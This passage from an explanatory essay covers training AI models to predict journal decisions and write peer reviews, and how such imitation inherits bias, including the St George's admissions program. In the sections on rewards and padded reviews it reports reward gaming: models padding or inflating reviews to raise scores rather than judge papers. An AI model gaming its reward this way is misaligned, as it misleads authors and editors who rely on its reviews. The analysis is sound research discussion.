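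Other research finds that untrained models can partly tell where work will appear. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), four models rated economics papers by their potential for the top five journals. They scored papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than papers from unranked journals. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) followed finance papers that a conference committee had selected. Papers that an untrained model scored one standard deviation higher were 44 percent more likely to appear in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. The predictive information came from the model's assessments of correctness and exposition, which a pitch mostly can't convey.

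### Later models

Gong and colleagues added GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and tested it in all eight fields. It averaged 32.4 percent when it answered immediately, and extended reasoning didn't help. They see this as evidence that general progress won't supply the missing judgment without training on a field's decisions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one additional model, particularly if much of the problem is the scale. No one appears to have published results on this benchmark for models released since then.

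In the closest later test, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Their benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one person had confidently rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and they estimate that other experts would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The models scored between about 41 and 60 percent. Only Fable 5, at 60 percent, was above chance, and only narrowly.

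This test uses pairs, so trouble with a four-tier scale can't explain the low scores. But the proposals may have been harder to tell apart than Gong's pairs, because a single AI system wrote all of them, while Gong's pairs came from journals of different standing. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, so reasoning evidently doesn't always damage this kind of judgment, though it didn't help GPT-5.5.

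Models show similar limits when they judge their own proposals. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models proposed experiments and ranked them, and a separate system then attempted them all. The models were better than random at picking the experiment that AI auditors valued most, but the results don't show that they did better than choosing whichever experiment each model had written down first.

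*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also supports the idea that the right examples matter more than a model's size. It trained small models to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a technical benchmark, and they matched or beat leading models that hadn't been trained on the task. The labels were measured results, so the advantage of training isn't limited to labels based on journal prestige.

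### What a journal tier leaves out

The training data contain no record of rejections, although Gong and colleagues describe their labels as traces of gatekeeping. An article in a limited journal may have been rejected by five better ones, or its authors may have sent it there first to reach the right readers. The label therefore combines the authors' choice of journal with the editors' decision. The data also leave out papers that were never published, and weeding out such papers is a large part of an editor's work.

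The tier is also a doubtful substitute for quality, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 998 quantum physics papers in seven ways, including citations, novelty, disruptiveness and the standing of the journal. The other six measures explained 74 percent of the variation in citations but only 17 percent of the variation in journal standing. These measures are crude and come from one field outside the social sciences, but they suggest that where a paper appears depends heavily on things other than its originality and influence.

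Gong and colleagues nevertheless prefer the journal's decision to later citations, the training signal in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026). One of their objections is that citations depend on prestige, but authors' reputations may also influence the journal's decision. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* found that adding a prominent male economist's name raised one model's ratings by 0.39 points, a third of the gap between papers from the top 25 journals and papers from unranked ones. Leaving names out of the pitch stops a model from reacting to them directly, but any influence they had on the journal's decision remains in the label.

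### When standards change

Gong and colleagues also trained models on 3,368 management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested them on the same set of articles published after June 2025. One model scored 46.7 percent, compared with 58.3 percent when trained on recent articles. Even when trained on the older articles, it beat every untrained model and the editors' vote, so much of what it had learned remained useful for at least five years.

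The older model rated pitches as exceptional 50 percent too often. Gong and colleagues infer that the field's taste had stayed much the same while its standards had risen, as submissions grew and acceptance rates fell. That is plausible, but changes in which research topics were popular could also have contributed, as could the older model's training set, which was a quarter smaller. If standards alone had changed, the older model would still rank pitches as well as the recent one, and a comparison test could check this. Either way, a journal that used such a model would have to retrain it regularly.

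### Using confident predictions for triage

Gong and colleagues suggest that journals act directly on a model's most confident predictions and keep peer review for the rest. This requires good calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A trained model assigns a probability to each of the four tiers, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

By this measure, the trained models' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Across all 24, the most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.5 was severely overconfident, with a typical gap of 63 percentage points between its confidence and accuracy. The editors' confidence in a rating had almost no relation to whether it was correct.

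The most striking result, that two of the management models were right about every pitch in their most confident tenth, is uncertain because each tenth contained only 12 pitches. A model whose true accuracy was 74 percent would have about a 3 percent chance of getting all 12 right. On the larger set of each model's most confident quarter of predictions, accuracy varied by field, from 58 percent for one political science model to 100 percent for one psychology model.

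Agreement between models is another possible signal. All four management models gave the same answer for 51 of the 120 pitches, and 36 of those answers were right. The 51 included 14 exceptional pitches, all of which the models placed correctly, and 16 limited pitches, six of which they placed too high.

A journal's actual submissions would be harder to sort than the test set, in which a quarter of the pitches were exceptional. In the March 2026 version of their study, Gong and colleagues put the acceptance rate of top management journals at 4 to 10 percent. The best management model found 80 percent of the exceptional pitches in the test and wrongly labeled 17 percent of the others as exceptional. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 submissions were exceptional, the model would flag 40 of them along with about 160 others, so only about one in five flagged papers would be exceptional. Flagging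 only the papers it was confident about would remove many of the false alarms, but a journal would have to measure the remaining error rate on its own submissions, including the ones it rejects.

Confidence also can't reveal an error that the whole field shares, because the record counts a prediction that repeats the error as correct.

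## Training on peer reviews and scores

A journal tier records only where an article was published. Open conference records also cover rejected papers and include each reviewer's rating and written reasons, so a model trained on them can learn to write reviews as well as predict verdicts. For about three quarters of ICLR papers, the best of these models give a rating that at least one official reviewer also gave. This result is weaker than it sounds and doesn't show that the models can find real flaws.

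### Where the reviews come from

PeerRead, a 2018 collection of papers and peer reviews, was an early source. Researchers used it mainly to predict scores and acceptance. According to Wu and colleagues, it has more papers than reviews and includes only accepted papers from NeurIPS. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) notes that it also lacks authors' replies and area chairs' summaries.

Most later corpora come from ICLR, which publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview. Other large conferences also use OpenReview, but many of their records lack a final decision or an area chair's summary. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* therefore uses only ICLR, and it leaves out withdrawn papers. *Gen-Review* (2025) includes both withdrawn and rejected papers so that researchers can also test reviewing models on weaker work. Few corpora cover other fields. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026)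 introduces PeerRTEx, a small corpus that includes biology and physics but contains only published papers.

| Corpus | Size | Source | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerRead | 14,700 papers, 10,700 reviews | Machine-learning and language-processing conferences, 2013–2017 | Some |
| *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* | 28,358 papers | ICLR, 2017–2025 | Yes, but no withdrawn papers |
| *Gen-Review* | 32,652 papers, 124,615 reviews | ICLR | Yes, and withdrawn papers |
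| PeerRTEx | 234 papers | Computer science (130), biology (80), physical sciences (24) | No |

Two other collections add information that these lack. *Paper Copilot* (2025) covers several conferences and includes timestamps, which let researchers reconstruct the order of reviews and replies. MOPRD, listed in Wu and colleagues' catalogue, contains 6,578 papers from the journal PeerJ with reviews, replies and decisions. Reviews can also be hard to connect with what happened to a paper later. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) combined two datasets into 77,845 reviews of 28,033 papers, but the records lacked standard identifiers that would link them easily to citation data.

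### Copying whole reviews

The simplest method is to fine-tune a model on reviews. OpenReviewer and the newer TrustReviewer were both built this way. To build TrustReviewer, Ho, Liu and colleagues collected ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2025 (*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, 2026). They discarded reviews that had no readable rating, had fewer than 600 characters or were repetitive, which left 112,743 paper-review pairs.

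For each pair, the model receives the main text of the paper and that year's ICLR review form. It learns to produce the reviewer's text, including the rating, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss adds up over the whole review:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid \text{paper}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. A review has hundreds of tokens and only one or two of them give the rating, so most of the loss depends on the wording. A model can greatly reduce the loss by learning how reviewers write, without getting much better at judging papers.

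Fine-tuning on separate reviews preserves some of the disagreement among reviewers, much as a soft label does. For example, a paper with ratings of 3, 6 and 8 appears in the training data three times, each time with a different answer.

Ho and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 papers they had kept out of its training. The table gives the share of papers for which each model's rating matched an official one, and the average distance between its rating and the reviewers' mean.

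| Model | Matched an official rating | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the base model | 33.9% | 2.68 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger general-purpose model | 61.9% | 1.34 |
| OpenReviewer | 73.1% | 1.11 |
| TrustReviewer | 73.9% | 1.08 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the base model's match rate. The difference between the two specialised models is too small to matter, because OpenReviewer's rate varied by more than a percentage point from run to run.

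The match rate is a lenient measure. A model's rating counts as a match if any of the reviewers gave it, so for the paper with ratings of 3, 6 and 8, all three numbers are correct. Papers that divide their reviewers are the easiest to match. Suppose that a third of all ratings were 6s and that each paper had four independent reviewers. A program that gave every paper a 6 would then match 80 percent of them:

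$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 = 0.80$$

Reviewers of the same paper tend to agree somewhat, so the true figure would be lower, but Ho and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a program. The distance from the mean is more informative because it penalises a rating of 3 for this paper by 2.67 points and a rating of 6 by only 0.33.

### Choosing the better of two papers

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to choose the better of two ICLR papers from their titles and abstracts.

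The researchers pair papers on similar topics, then add random pairs. They keep a pair only if the mean review scores differ by at least 1.5 points, because smaller gaps are noisier, and they use each paper only once. The model first learns to imitate comparisons that another language model wrote. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it writes several comparisons of each pair. A comparison earns a reward of 5 if it picks the paper with the higher mean score and 0 if it doesn't. Training then depends on how each reward differs from the average for that pair:

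$$A_l = R_l - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_k$$

Here $R_l$ is the reward for comparison $l$, and $G$ is the number of comparisons. If six of eight comparisons are right, the average reward is 3.75. The right comparisons get an $A$ of 1.25, which makes them more likely in future, and the wrong ones get −3.75, which makes them less likely. If all eight are right, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

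To rank a whole conference, the model compares 5 percent of all possible pairs. For 1,000 papers, that is about 25,000 comparisons, or 50 per paper. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gives each paper $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ that best explains the results:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

A paper whose strength is one unit higher should win 73 percent of the time. The system accepts the top 31.4 percent of papers, which was ICLR's average acceptance rate in 2023 and 2024.

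On ICLR 2025 papers, the trained model put 64.5 percent of pairs in the same order as the reviewers' mean scores, up from 52.9 percent before training. Its decisions to accept or reject were right 71.9 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.35. That accuracy is unimpressive by itself, since rejecting every paper would be right 68.6 percent of the time at the same acceptance rate. On papers from ICML and NeurIPS, which it hadn't trained on, the model ranked accepted papers well above rejected ones on average. Training also removed a tendency to prefer whichever paper came first.

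The researchers report an average improvement of 21.8 percent over DeepReview-14B, an earlier system twice the size that writes full reviews. Much of this comes from one of their eight metrics, which measures how well a model chooses its top 20 papers, and the average improvement is about 10 percent without it. The two systems are nearly equal at ordering pairs of papers, at 64.5 and 64.2 percent. A model that never sees a paper's methods or results can therefore predict reviewers' preferences about as well as one that writes detailed critiques, so success on this test doesn't require finding flaws.

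### Rewarding several qualities at once

Reinforcement learning can also reward the text of a review. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for an accurate rating with one for a good review. The system first writes three questions about a paper and searches for related work that might answer them. It then reasons about the paper and writes a review with a rating.

The reward for the rating is

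$$R_{rc} = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the reviewers' mean rating, $\hat{s}$ is the model's and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If $\sigma$ is 1, an error of one point earns 0.61 and an error of two points earns 0.14. A second term, $R_f$, subtracts a point for every required part of the review that is missing. The system weights and adds these two terms and limits the result to between 0 and 1, which gives $R_{rule}$.

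A separate language model compares the new review with a reference review based on human ones. It considers qualities such as factual accuracy, detail and clarity, and $R_{judge}$ is 1 if it prefers the new review and 0 otherwise. The final reward gives both parts equal weight:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{rule} + 0.5\,R_{judge}$$

Zeng and colleagues trained a model on about 17,900 papers, most from ICLR. Average ratings between 5 and 6 are so common that a model can do well by predicting ratings near the middle, so the researchers used fewer of those papers and more with extreme ratings. Even with this change, the model gave most papers a rating of about 6 when they skipped fine-tuning and started directly with reinforcement learning.

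The correlation between the model's and the reviewers' rankings of 472 ICLR 2025 papers rose from 0.34 after fine-tuning to 0.63 after reinforcement learning. The mean squared error fell only from 2.83 to 2.59, so a typical error was still about 1.6 points. Another language model graded the reviews from 1 to 5, and the average grade for correct claims rose from 4.18 to 4.52. When Zeng and colleagues removed the judge's half of the reward, the reviews were no better than after fine-tuning, so rewarding accurate ratings alone had not taught the model to write better critiques.

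In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) split review quality into nine terms. Eight measure the share of sentences that serve a particular purpose, such as criticising, giving an example or suggesting a solution. The ninth, METEOR, measures how many words the review shares with the manuscript. They trained one model with the terms weighted equally and another with weights estimated from people's choices between pairs of reviews.

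The estimated weights put 8.67 of a total of 9 on METEOR, 0.16 on suggestions, 0.11 on importance and relevance, and 0.01 on each of the rest, including criticism. Part of the imbalance arises because METEOR scores are usually low, but the term still dominates. A METEOR score of 0.1 adds 0.87 to the reward, while a review made up entirely of suggestions would earn only 0.16 for them. The resulting model wrote long, redundant reviews, and Taechoyotin and Acuna judged the equally weighted model to be better. The estimate came from only 130 samples and predicted people's choices poorly, so it is weak evidence about what readers want, but it shows how a crude measure can dominate a reward that developers fit to human preferences.

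The equally weighted model's reviews received more than twice the average reward of human reviews. However, the reward counts critical sentences without checking them, so a false criticism adds as much as a true one. Taechoyotin and Acuna did not have experts compare the reviews blind, and they say that such a test should confirm their findings.

### Matching reviewers and finding flaws

The common metrics measure different things:

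| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the model's rating equals one that a reviewer gave |
| Absolute or squared error | How far the model's rating is from the reviewers' mean |
| Pairwise accuracy or rank correlation | Whether the model orders papers as the reviewers' scores do |
| ROUGE or METEOR | How much wording a review shares with another text |
| Comment recall | What share of the human reviewers' comments the model also makes |
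| Grade from a language model | Whether another model thinks the review is good |

Suppose a proof contains a fatal error that all the reviewers missed, and they gave the paper an 8. A model that finds the error and rates the paper 3 will score badly on the first three metrics. Its most important comment will add nothing to its recall, because no reviewer made it. A language model acting as judge might recognise the error, but only if it can follow the proof.

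A direct test needs papers with known errors. Wu and colleagues describe one that counts an error as found only if two language models agree that the review identified it. They also describe ReviewCritique, in which experts examined the reviews of 100 papers sentence by sentence and labelled 23 kinds of deficiency. They call testing on papers with known flaws a promising first step, but think judging complex experimental designs is still very hard to automate. They say OpenReviewer writes coherent critiques but can't distinguish incremental from groundbreaking work without wider knowledge of the field.

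### Longer reviews get higher ratings

If matching past reviews isn't enough, developers could ask people which reviews are good and train a reward model on the answers. A randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022 found a serious problem with such ratings. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues padded ten reviews of 200 to 300 words to between 600 and 850 words with useless text, such as repeated instructions and passages copied from the reviewed paper's abstract. (This Goldberg is a computer scientist, not the psychologist who modelled clinicians.)

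The researchers randomly assigned 458 reviewers to evaluate either a short review or a padded one. On a seven-point scale, the short reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. The padded reviews also scored higher on each criterion, including how well the reviewer understood the paper and supported the claims in the review.

A reward model trained on these ratings would probably learn to score longer reviews higher. Reinforcement learning would make this worse, because the model being trained could raise its score by adding words. Copying the abstract, which helped in the trial, would also raise REMOR's METEOR term. ReviewRL's reviews grew longer early in training too, although Zeng and colleagues interpret this as greater detail, and nobody has shown that their judge scores padded reviews higher. Developers can check for this by padding reviews and seeing whether the reward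 model's scores rise.

Authors' opinions have a different bias. In an observational part of the study, authors gave an average of 4.65 to reviews that recommended accepting their paper and 3.24 to reviews that recommended rejecting it. The bias remained when the researchers compared reviews that other people had rated similarly. A reward model trained on authors' ratings could therefore learn to be lenient. Goldberg and colleagues also found about as much inconsistency and subjectivity in ratings of reviews as in NeurIPS reviewers' ratings of papers, so asking people to rate the reviews doesn't avoid the noise found in the original scores.

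### Training on AI-written reviews

Reviewers now use language models, and some of the generated text ends up in the public record. Ho and colleagues tested what happens when later models train on that text. They first trained a reviewer model on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, most of which predate the widespread use of ChatGPT for reviewing, and had it review ICLR 2024 papers. They then made four copies of the model and trained each further on a set of 2024 reviews, 0, 33, 66 or 100 percent of which the model had written. The training was otherwise identical, and all four copies reviewed the same 2,000 held-out papers.

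They measured the variety of the ratings by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of reviews that gave rating $k$. Entropy is 0 if every paper gets the same rating and rises as the model uses more of the scale. It was 2.31 for the model trained only on official reviews, equivalent to using 5.0 ratings equally often, and 2.18 for the model trained only on AI-written reviews, equivalent to 4.5. The model trained on AI-written reviews gave more 6s (40.0 percent, compared with 33.4 percent) and fewer 3s (11.2 percent, compared with 20.1 percent).

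Most of this narrowing appeared at the first step, when 33 percent of the training reviews were AI-written. Entropy was already down to 2.14, the lowest of the four, and only 8.9 percent of ratings were 3s. A training set with a minority of AI-written reviews can thus narrow a model's ratings as much as one made up entirely of them.

The text of the reviews also became more uniform. Each model reviewed every paper three times, and the researchers measured how far apart the three reviews were in meaning. The average distance fell steadily from 0.159 to 0.142, or about 11 percent. Reviews of different papers became about 5 percent less varied. In one example, the model trained on official reviews listed several distinct weaknesses of a paper, while the model trained on AI-written reviews repeated that the results were "not convincing enough".

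The change had little effect on the usual measure of accuracy, the share of papers on which the model matched an official rating, which fell from 74.6 to 72.5 percent. But when an official reviewer had given a 3, the model's chance of also giving a 3 fell from 36.0 to 21.8 percent. A developer who watched only the match rate could miss that the model had largely stopped giving low ratings.

One likely cause is the sampling temperature. Ho and colleagues generated reviews at 0.6, which favours the most probable words. Common judgments therefore appear more often in the reviews than the model's own probabilities would imply, and the next model learns from those reviews. A low temperature can make a single model more accurate, but it leaves fewer minority judgments in a training set.

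A second round of training with AI-written reviews made the effect stronger. Ho and colleagues compared models first trained on a mix containing 33 percent AI-written reviews to models first trained only on official ones. After another round with AI-written reviews, the first group's reviews of the same paper were a further 3 to 8 percent closer together. After another round with only official reviews, the two groups' reviews were about equally varied, so fresh human judgments may restore much of the lost variety.

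The researchers also tried to fix the model without retraining it, using a method called activation steering. They took 500 papers, each with an official review and one from the model trained entirely on AI-written reviews, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each review. The average difference between the two gave them a direction from AI-written towards official reviews, and they added a fraction of it to the model's activity as it wrote.

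Steering recovered almost half of the lost match rate but only about an eighth of the lost entropy. Reviews of different papers became slightly more varied, while reviews of the same paper became even more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.142 to 0.132. Steering also raised TrustReviewer's match rate from 73.9 to 75.4 percent. A single average direction can shift all of a model's reviews towards official ones, but it is not obvious how it could restore the differences between reviewers.

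The study covers one family of models and one conference, and some of the measured variety may be stylistic. More variety isn't always better, since some unusual judgments are wrong, and Ho and colleagues didn't test whether the lost judgments were the valid ones.

How much this matters depends on how many official reviews are AI-written. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that language models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at leading AI conferences. The share was higher close to deadlines and among reviewers who reported low confidence. Models have improved a lot since then, so the share is probably higher now.

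Real AI-written reviews may also be more uniform than the ones in the experiment, which came from a model trained on human reviews. In the same study, the distance between reviews of the same paper was 0.152 for TrustReviewer and 0.048 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model closer to what a hurried reviewer might use. But reviewers use different models and edit the results, which would restore some variety. Developers can limit the problem by training on reviews from before 2023, but those reviews reflect the field and its standards at the time.

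## How imitation carries over past discrimination and error

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. The program imitated the school's admissions staff, who had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, so it marked them down too. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated breaches of race relations law, found the school guilty of discrimination.

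Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, had written the program to save work. According to *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), the school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies in how staff chose candidates, the advantage Goldberg and Dawes had found in their formulas. Franglen studied the staff's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program made all the initial selections. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race.

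### High agreement with a biased panel

The program took on the panel's discrimination as it was adjusted to match the panel's grades, so the high correlation was not a safeguard. The panel gave lower grades to women and to applicants with foreign names, and a program that ignored sex and names would have matched those grades less well. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias that already existed.

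Even a comparison with a fair panel could have looked reassuring. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, roughly 500 of 2,000. Suppose a fair panel would have interviewed the 60 rejected applicants instead of 60 the program selected. The panel and the program would have disagreed on 120 applicants and agreed on the other 1,880, or 94 percent, even though 12 percent of the interviews went to the wrong people.

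The makeup of the school's student body didn't raise suspicion either. About 12 percent of its students had names that sounded non-European, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. These figures mean little unless we also know the applicants' race, which the national application form didn't record.

Some staff did know about the problem. Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who reported the program to the commission, describes what happened in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, warned that the program discriminated, and a manager told Evans to keep the matter confidential.

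### More data and the same penalty

Suppose a panel takes 5 points off the grades of one group of applicants, who are just as good as everyone else. Individual grades also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer who has $n$ past grades from each group can estimate the gap between the groups with a typical random error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10^2}{n}}$$

| Past grades from each group | Average estimate of the gap | Typical random error |
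|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 points | 2.8 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 0.1 points |

Chance could hide most of the penalty in 25 grades from each group, but a model trained on 10,000 from each will learn it almost exactly. More data from the same panel makes the model reproduce the penalty more closely, just as Goldberg's models reproduced the clinicians' mistaken weights.

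### Surnames and birthplaces as substitutes for race

Removing race from the data would not have prevented the discrimination at St George's, which never had data on race. The program inferred it from surnames and places of birth.

A model can make the same inference without anyone designing it to. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and that a panel takes 5 points off each of their grades. A developer deletes race from the data but keeps a marker for non-European surnames, which 180 of the minority applicants and 40 of the other 800 have. The average penalties for people with and without such a surname are

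$$\frac{180 \times 5}{220} = 4.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20 \times 5}{780} = 0.1$$

If the applicants are otherwise alike, a model fitted to the grades will deduct about 4 points for the surname. Most of the original penalty remains, and 40 people whom the panel never penalised also lose points. If the developer also includes birthplace as an input, the model can identify the penalised group more accurately.

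Sometimes the selectors themselves react to a substitute for a trait, such as a surname that suggests ethnicity. McManus, Richards and colleagues followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990 (*Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, 1995). Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were judging ethnicity by the name. Deleting ethnic origin from these records but keeping surnames would have removed almost none of the discrimination.

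Manuscripts contain many more possible clues to where their authors work. An expensive dataset or a fashionable topic may indicate a wealthy university, and a model that reads the full text can learn such associations without seeing an author's name.

### Prestige in peer review

Experiments show that reviewers treat a paper differently when they know who wrote it. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, assigned its 2017 submissions both single-blind reviewers, who saw the authors' names, and double-blind reviewers, who didn't. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) found that seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies. At that rate, a famous author's paper with a 50 percent chance of a favourable recommendation under double-blind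 review would have a 62 percent chance under single-blind review. The odds were lower for female authors, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, found a larger effect with a single paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Rejection was recommended by 23 percent of reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 48 percent of those who saw no name, and 65 percent of those who saw only the little-known author's name. A model trained on such reviews would receive different labels for the same text.

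It is less clear whether reviewers mark down unknown authors or only favour famous ones. Huber and colleagues' results suggest they do both. But *Does double blind peer review reduce bias?* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a comparison in which the lowest-ranked third of research groups gained nothing from double-blind review, perhaps because reviewers already treated those authors as more or less anonymous.

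Journals also seem to favour well-connected authors. *Merit or networks?* (Li, 2026) used a language model to score the ideas in 6,208 economics working papers without showing it the authors' names. Like Gong and colleagues' models, it had learned from journal tiers. Among papers it rated only fair, 1.9 percent of those by unconnected authors reached one of the five leading journals, compared with 14.1 percent of those by highly connected authors. Connections included links to editors and the prestige of the author's institution.

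This comparison probably overstates favouritism, because it holds only the idea score constant. Connected authors' papers were also better executed, and overall, execution explained more of where papers were published than connections did. But for the five leading journals, connections explained more than execution, even when Li included both in the analysis. Labels from these journals may therefore be the most affected by prestige, though editors might also know something relevant about an author that Li couldn't measure.

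### Highly cited papers that journals rejected

Imitation can also reproduce mistakes unrelated to who the author is. Siler, Lee and Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. Some of the rejected papers received more citations than any of the accepted ones, and a model that perfectly imitated the journals' decisions would have rejected them too.

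The finding is less damning than it sounds because the accepted papers still received more citations on average. There were also about 12 published rejections for every acceptance, so even good editors would have missed some future successes. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also supports the journals' judgment, since it found that rejected papers received 40 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

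Theodora Bloom, executive editor of the *BMJ*, one of the three journals, replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014) that its editors wanted research that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership, and weren't trying to select papers for citations. Bloom also noted that editors had rejected 12 of the 14 highly cited papers without sending them to reviewers. Reviewers assess whether the work is sound, while editors also ask whether it suits their readers. A model trained only on the decision to reject doesn't get the reason for it, and may learn to treat a sound paper that didn't suit one journal as bad.

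### Novelty

Researchers often say that reviewers also penalise novel work. Li refers to "a documented bias against novel work", and *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) mentions in passing that reviewers discount such work. If this is true, a model trained on past decisions would learn to favour conventional research.

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), the largest direct test of whether journals are biased against novelty, found no such bias. It examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The average acceptance rate was 32 percent, and the most novel fifth of manuscripts were accepted 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, editors favoured novel papers even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

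Teplitskiy and colleagues measured novelty from the pairs of journals in a manuscript's references. A paper counted as novel if its most unusual pairs were rare in other papers, and as conventional if its typical pairs were common. Papers that were both novel and conventional generally did best. The most conventional fifth had an advantage of 19.9 points over the least conventional, although *Cell* was an exception. Journals therefore seem to welcome an unusual combination within otherwise familiar work, but may still penalize papers that are unfamiliar throughout.

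The researchers mostly had to calculate novelty from published versions, so they were missing about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected. If many of those were novel papers that never found a publisher, the measured advantage for novelty would be too large. But the result also held in a subset of *Cell* submissions for which the researchers had the original manuscripts.

The best-known evidence on the other side covers only published papers. *Bias against Novelty in Science*, by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, found that novel papers tend to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of average citations) than expected. Higher-impact journals may have rejected these papers, or their authors may never have submitted them there.

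Grant panels may be more biased against novelty than journals are. Teplitskiy and colleagues note that many studies of funding find a preference for conservative projects. One explanation is that a surprising idea seems unlikely at first, and applicants have no results yet to persuade the panel. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about copying this bias from grant decisions than from journal decisions. But a model that judges papers from short pitches without results, as Gong and colleagues' models do, also lacks the evidence that might have persuaded a journal's reviewers.

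### Auditing a model

Defenders of imitation can reply that a biased model is easier to expose and correct than a biased committee. In November 1986, Collier exposed the St George's program in minutes. Collier happened to pass the office where Evans was processing applications and asked Evans to change one applicant's details. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Nobody could have run this test on the selection panel, because its members would have noticed that they were grading the same application twice.

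The program's rules were also easy to change, since Franglen could have removed sex and race from the calculation. Yet the school had relied on the program for years, and the test happened only by chance. Even if a model's bias is easy to measure, somebody has to measure it and have the power to act on the result.

Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, ten published papers under 40 invented names and four university affiliations, and collected 402,500 responses. When the model acted as an editor, the scores it gave for quality were about 1 percent lower if the university was less prestigious. When it acted as a reviewer, it recommended rejection 7.2 percent of the time for less prestigious universities, compared with 6.7 percent for more prestigious ones, though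 this result was statistically fragile.

These effects are small, but all ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, so few decisions were close. Prestige could matter more for borderline submissions. Checking only the final ratings can also understate bias. Howell and colleagues describe another audit, of nine models, in which biases that seemed muted in the final ratings reappeared in the underlying probabilities.

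Swapping names can't detect every inherited bias. A model that never receives an author's name or university would pass the test even if it had learned to penalise topics that are common at less prestigious universities. To find this bias, auditors would have to compare the model's scores for different groups, so they would need to know each person's group. For this reason the commission recommended that the medical school application form ask about racial origin. A developer can give this information to the auditors and withhold it from the model.

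A difference between groups doesn't prove bias, because the groups may differ in merit. To tell whether bias is the cause, auditors need a measure of merit that doesn't come from the gatekeepers themselves, such as the outcomes researchers have used to study bail decisions and medical labels.

### Masking identity

Masking hides a submitter's identity from whoever judges the submission. Its effect depends on whether the institution masked the original submissions or a developer masks the training data afterwards. Removing names afterwards leaves any bias in the old labels, as with Gong and colleagues' pitches, and the model can learn to reproduce that bias from other cues in the text.

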